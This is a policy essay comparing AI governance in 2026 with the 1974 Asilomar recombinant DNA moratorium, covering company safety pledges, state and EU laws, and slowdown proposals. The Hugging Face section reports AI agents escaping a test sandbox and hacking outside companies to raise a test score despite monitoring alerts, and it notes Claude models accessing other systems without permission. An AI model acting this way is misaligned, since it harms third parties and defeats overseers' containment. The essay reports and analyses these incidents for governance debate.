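The strongest public reaction to a broken promise came nine months after it was broken. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint declaration against the company. The signatories said Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also accused it of racing to build self-improving AI that it admitted could escape human control.

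The charge about the pledges is accurate except for the word "quietly", since Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length. The signatories had little else in common. They included Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which had a much worse safety grade than Anthropic. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) highlighted Verdon's presence among them. Some of them would presumably have criticised Anthropic just as harshly if it had kept its promise and paused.

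*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. Anthropic's share sale nevertheless raised over $81 billion, the most in history, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors had only a day to react to the statement, but they had known about the February change for months, and any concerns they had about it did not stop them from buying. A reputation for safety may still matter to employees and regulators, who have different reasons for caring about it.

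### Restraints that held

The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, including software that screens conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, are still in force. Anthropic says that its old policy made it build them and that complying was manageable. The company kept that part of the policy but dropped the part that might have stopped its work.

In a second, much more expensive case, Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The dispute had come to a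 head in February, the same week Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept these two limits even as a rival took the business, so competition does not defeat every restraint. But the limits are all that remains of a much wider reluctance to do military work.

Anthropic also restricts who can use some of its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. The 2023 policy had proposed this kind of tiered access, which is easier to sustain than a pause because the company can keep selling the model.

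The newest restraint concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found weaknesses in it, and The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

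The advice to withhold details of the ferret flu experiments lasted only a few months, partly because health officials needed the information. People who maintain encryption software similarly need to know what is broken. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. If they do, the two companies will be withholding findings that their rivals already have.

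## Whether the biological precedents apply to AI

In 1974 one government agency paid for most recombinant DNA research, and hardly anyone stood to make money from it. AI companies depend on investors and customers, so a government has much less power over them. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, the White House responded with a voluntary agreement. Some American states now require AI companies to keep their published safety promises, but the companies can still rewrite those promises.

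### The case for a second Asilomar

According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, whenever a powerful new technology appears, someone asks "Is this another Asilomar moment?" In 2017 AI researchers met at the same Californian conference centre and drew up principles, including that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

The comparison with the biologists of 1974 is attractive because they acted before anyone got hurt, understood the experiments better than any legislator did, and put off work they wanted to do. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* adds that oversight proved compatible with innovation, and that the journalists at the meeting let the public see how the scientists reached their decisions. Katja Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)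 concluded that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general, even though the dangers that prompted it were "effectively nonexistent".

The study also found that those dangers were fairly immediate, not long-term. That used to be a good reason to doubt the comparison with AI, because many AI researchers worried about machines that did not exist yet. It is a weaker reason now that AI models have broken into real companies' computers.

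In March 2023 an open letter like Berg's asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed and then started an AI company. The eleven biologists of 1974 were among the few people who could do the experiments, so their own restraint had some effect, while most of the people who signed in 2023 had no such work to put off.

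### How the starting points differ

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A few laboratories, though numbers soon grew | A few leading companies, with Chinese developers close behind |
| Who paid | Mostly the NIH | Investors and customers |
| Commercial stakes | Almost none | Among the largest in any industry |
| Definition of the work | Two types of experiment | Usually the computing power used in training |
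| How outsiders learned of breaches | Published papers and talk among colleagues | Company disclosures, victims and leaks |

The number of developers is the smallest of these problems. Training a leading AI model is so expensive that an agreement among a few companies would cover most of the work, whereas thousands of laboratories were making recombinant DNA within ten years.

The difference in funding matters more. In 2014 the White House could halt risky flu experiments by withholding grants. It can refuse to buy an AI company's products, but a company with enough private customers can survive that, as Anthropic has.

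The money at stake also makes agreement harder. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetically modified organisms, points out that private companies were rarely involved in biotechnology in 1975 and are now everywhere. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Commercial interest doesn't rule out restraint, since most early biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. But those companies built their businesses with the guidelines already in place, while AI companies would have to accept new limits on existing businesses.

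The restricted work is also hard to define in AI. The 1974 letter described experiments that scientists suspected were dangerous. AI laws most often identify models by the number of calculations used to train them, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. A company can usually estimate this number before training, but it only roughly indicates what the model will be able to do.

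Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations to become good at planning cyberattacks. If researchers find a method that is ten times more efficient, another company can build an equally capable model with 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold. Critics of an earlier Californian bill raised this objection, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and added that a fixed number might eventually cover routine models too. The European Commission can avoid part of the problem by designating smaller models as risky based on their capabilities. Regulators of pathogen research face a similar choice between using a clear list and judging results.

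Breaches are also harder to detect in AI. A biologist who ignored the 1974 moratorium could not have published the results without revealing the breach, and an unpublished experiment would have done little for a career. An AI company can profit from a model without describing how it was made. OpenAI, for example, refused to explain how it had trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

### The questions Asilomar left out

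Benjamin Hurlbut, the Arizona State scholar who credited the budget clause with maintaining a limit on embryo editing, is much less impressed by Asilomar. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he argues that its real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves and so earn the public's trust, rather than the rules. He thinks this may have secured the public's acquiescence for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust". In earlier work on genome editing, he objected that experts who govern themselves also decide which questions everyone else gets to discuss.

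According to the historian Charles Weiner, the 1975 meeting dealt with the safety of the new tools, "the means, not the ends", and excluded the genetic alteration of humans. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes him.

Paul Berg had answered this kind of criticism long before Hurlbut's essay. He said the organisers kept the agenda narrow on purpose, because they had only a few days, the safety of the experiments was urgent and altering humans was still far off. Defenders can also point out that outsiders joined the discussion later, on the NIH's advisory committee and on the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

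Berg's answer is reasonable as a defence of a four-day meeting, but it works less well as a reason to copy the meeting, because a temporary agenda can become permanent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the question for him was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and nearly all of his proposals are about how to build AI. Some of his critics want AI companies to stop, and a conference on safeguards would give them little chance to argue for that.

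About 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting on biotechnology, where AI was on the agenda mainly for its uses in biology. Participants drafted and endorsed 27 "entreaties", now archived at Rice University. Biosafety Now, which wants tighter control of pathogen research, reported in *spineless again* that no consensus had emerged on AI. It also complained that participants were keener to discuss mirror life, which is perhaps a decade away, than dangerous viruses already in laboratory freezers. Limits on mirror life are easier to agree on because nobody can make it yet, whereas companies already make AI.

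### The Hugging Face break-in

An injury, a near miss or a forecast of harm can prompt restraint in research. The case for restraint in recombinant DNA research rested only on a forecast. For years the same was true of AI, where the forecast was that people would lose control of machines cleverer than themselves.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

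OpenAI's later technical report was embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

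The break-ins harmed the companies that were hacked, but the Hugging Face case was closer to a near miss than a full loss of control, because the agents were trying to get a better test score and their developers were able to stop them. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's containment and monitoring were inadequate, but weaker evidence that a future model would try to take power from people. Those concerned mainly with containment will want better test environments, while those who fear a model taking power will want slower development. The suspicion that a laboratory leak caused COVID-19 allowed the same kind of disagreement about which rule to adopt.

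On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it hacking other systems
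- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee would not have helped much if the executives had dismissed their warnings too.

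The White House stopped funding some flu research within about three months of the 2014 laboratory accidents, which injured nobody. The AI break-ins did have victims, but ten weeks later they had led only to a voluntary pact. The responses differed partly because the government was paying for the flu research. Trump's dislike of new AI rules also mattered, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that Congress was in no hurry to pass any either.

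Binding rules existed by then, but legislators had mostly written them before the summer. For example, Illinois had enacted an AI safety law by October that its legislators were already considering in June.

A steady stream of incidents could make people more or less cautious. Each new one may remind the public of the danger. But if thousands pass without serious harm, engineers may come to treat them as a normal part of testing, much as bridge designers grew confident after a run of successes.

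### Which promises the law enforces

Most American AI safety law makes companies keep whatever promises they have made, rather than setting what they must promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable by the state.

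SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks, but it does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did roughly that in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 could therefore penalise a company for secretly breaking such a promise, but not for openly withdrawing it.

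New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further by forbidding companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators had agreed to changes that would bring it closer to California's law and remove the ban.

| Rule | Must a company keep its published promises? | What does the rule fix? |
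|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, until it publishes a revision | Subjects to cover and incidents to report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on similar terms | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | Its main duties do not depend on promises | Companies must assess and reduce serious risks |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Four layers of control |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the American approach by arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The argument is serious, because the fixed requirements in Anthropic's own policy kept going out of date. The drawback is that a company has a reason to promise less if a state can fine it for breaking a promise. Public embarrassment may limit this, because anyone can compare companies' frameworks.

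The EU AI Act goes further in specifying what companies must do. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale accidents or help with weapons, whether or not they have promised to. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the Act, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

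Even the European rules leave companies some discretion. Under the code of practice that many use to show compliance, companies are expected to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and hold back models that don't meet them.

Congress could override the state laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a gentler form of override, which an AI developer proposed in June 2026. Congress would copy the main state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own.

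That would extend the protections to the whole country, but it would also let Congress loosen them everywhere with one vote, whereas at present California, New York and Illinois would each have to act. Amodei wants federal law to be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic does accept some limits on the states, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports "surgical" federal control of the specific safety functions that a federal law covers.

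### Plans to slow down together

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI supported the letter, and Altman said his company had helped shape its wording.

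Many of the signatories build the systems they are worried about, so they resemble the biologists of 1974 more than the signatories of 2023 did. But a biologist who ran a laboratory could put off an experiment, while most AI employees can only refuse to work on a project or resign, and their employer can give the work to someone else.

Amodei called for a slower pace in September and published more detailed proposals on 30 November. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block dangerous training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

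The waiting period is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps build a better one. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each new model and can't make any progress during the wait. In two years, it would produce about six models with no wait, four with a 60-day wait, and about three and a half with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

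Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would still allow more than five models in that example. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation to investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

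Anthropic delayed its work on its own in November, though it had refused in February to promise such a pause. This shows that competition leaves a leading company some room for caution, but the delay was short and Anthropic is not obliged to repeat it.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No company wants to slow down alone | When to slow down, and by how much |
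| Outside evaluators | Outsiders cannot see breaches | Who acts on what they find |
| Legal waiting period | Competition between American companies | Foreign developers |
| Government power to block models | Companies can rewrite their promises | A government that wants speed may not use it |
| US–China incident hotline | Rival governments may learn of accidents too late | Neither side has to hold back |

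None of these measures is aimed at turnover or fading memory, though a statute would help with both.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. People on the left have a similar worry. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

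The charge is more plausible for audits and resident evaluators than for the waiting period. Audits and evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they are a heavier burden for small competitors, unless the law exempts small companies, as California's does. The waiting period would mostly affect companies with the strongest models and give everyone else time to catch up. Sacks's objection is also hard to reconcile with his support for the September accord, which left the same companies to police themselves. The scientists who asked for the recombinant DNA rules also helped to write them, which was a reason to have outsiders on the committee rather than to do without rules.

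American rules can't settle the competition with China. In September the White House announced a hotline through which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it whether the other was holding back, which a country needs to know before it slows down itself.

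Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions might keep American companies far enough ahead that they could accept a delay without losing their lead. They also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that an American request to slow down is another way of keeping China behind.
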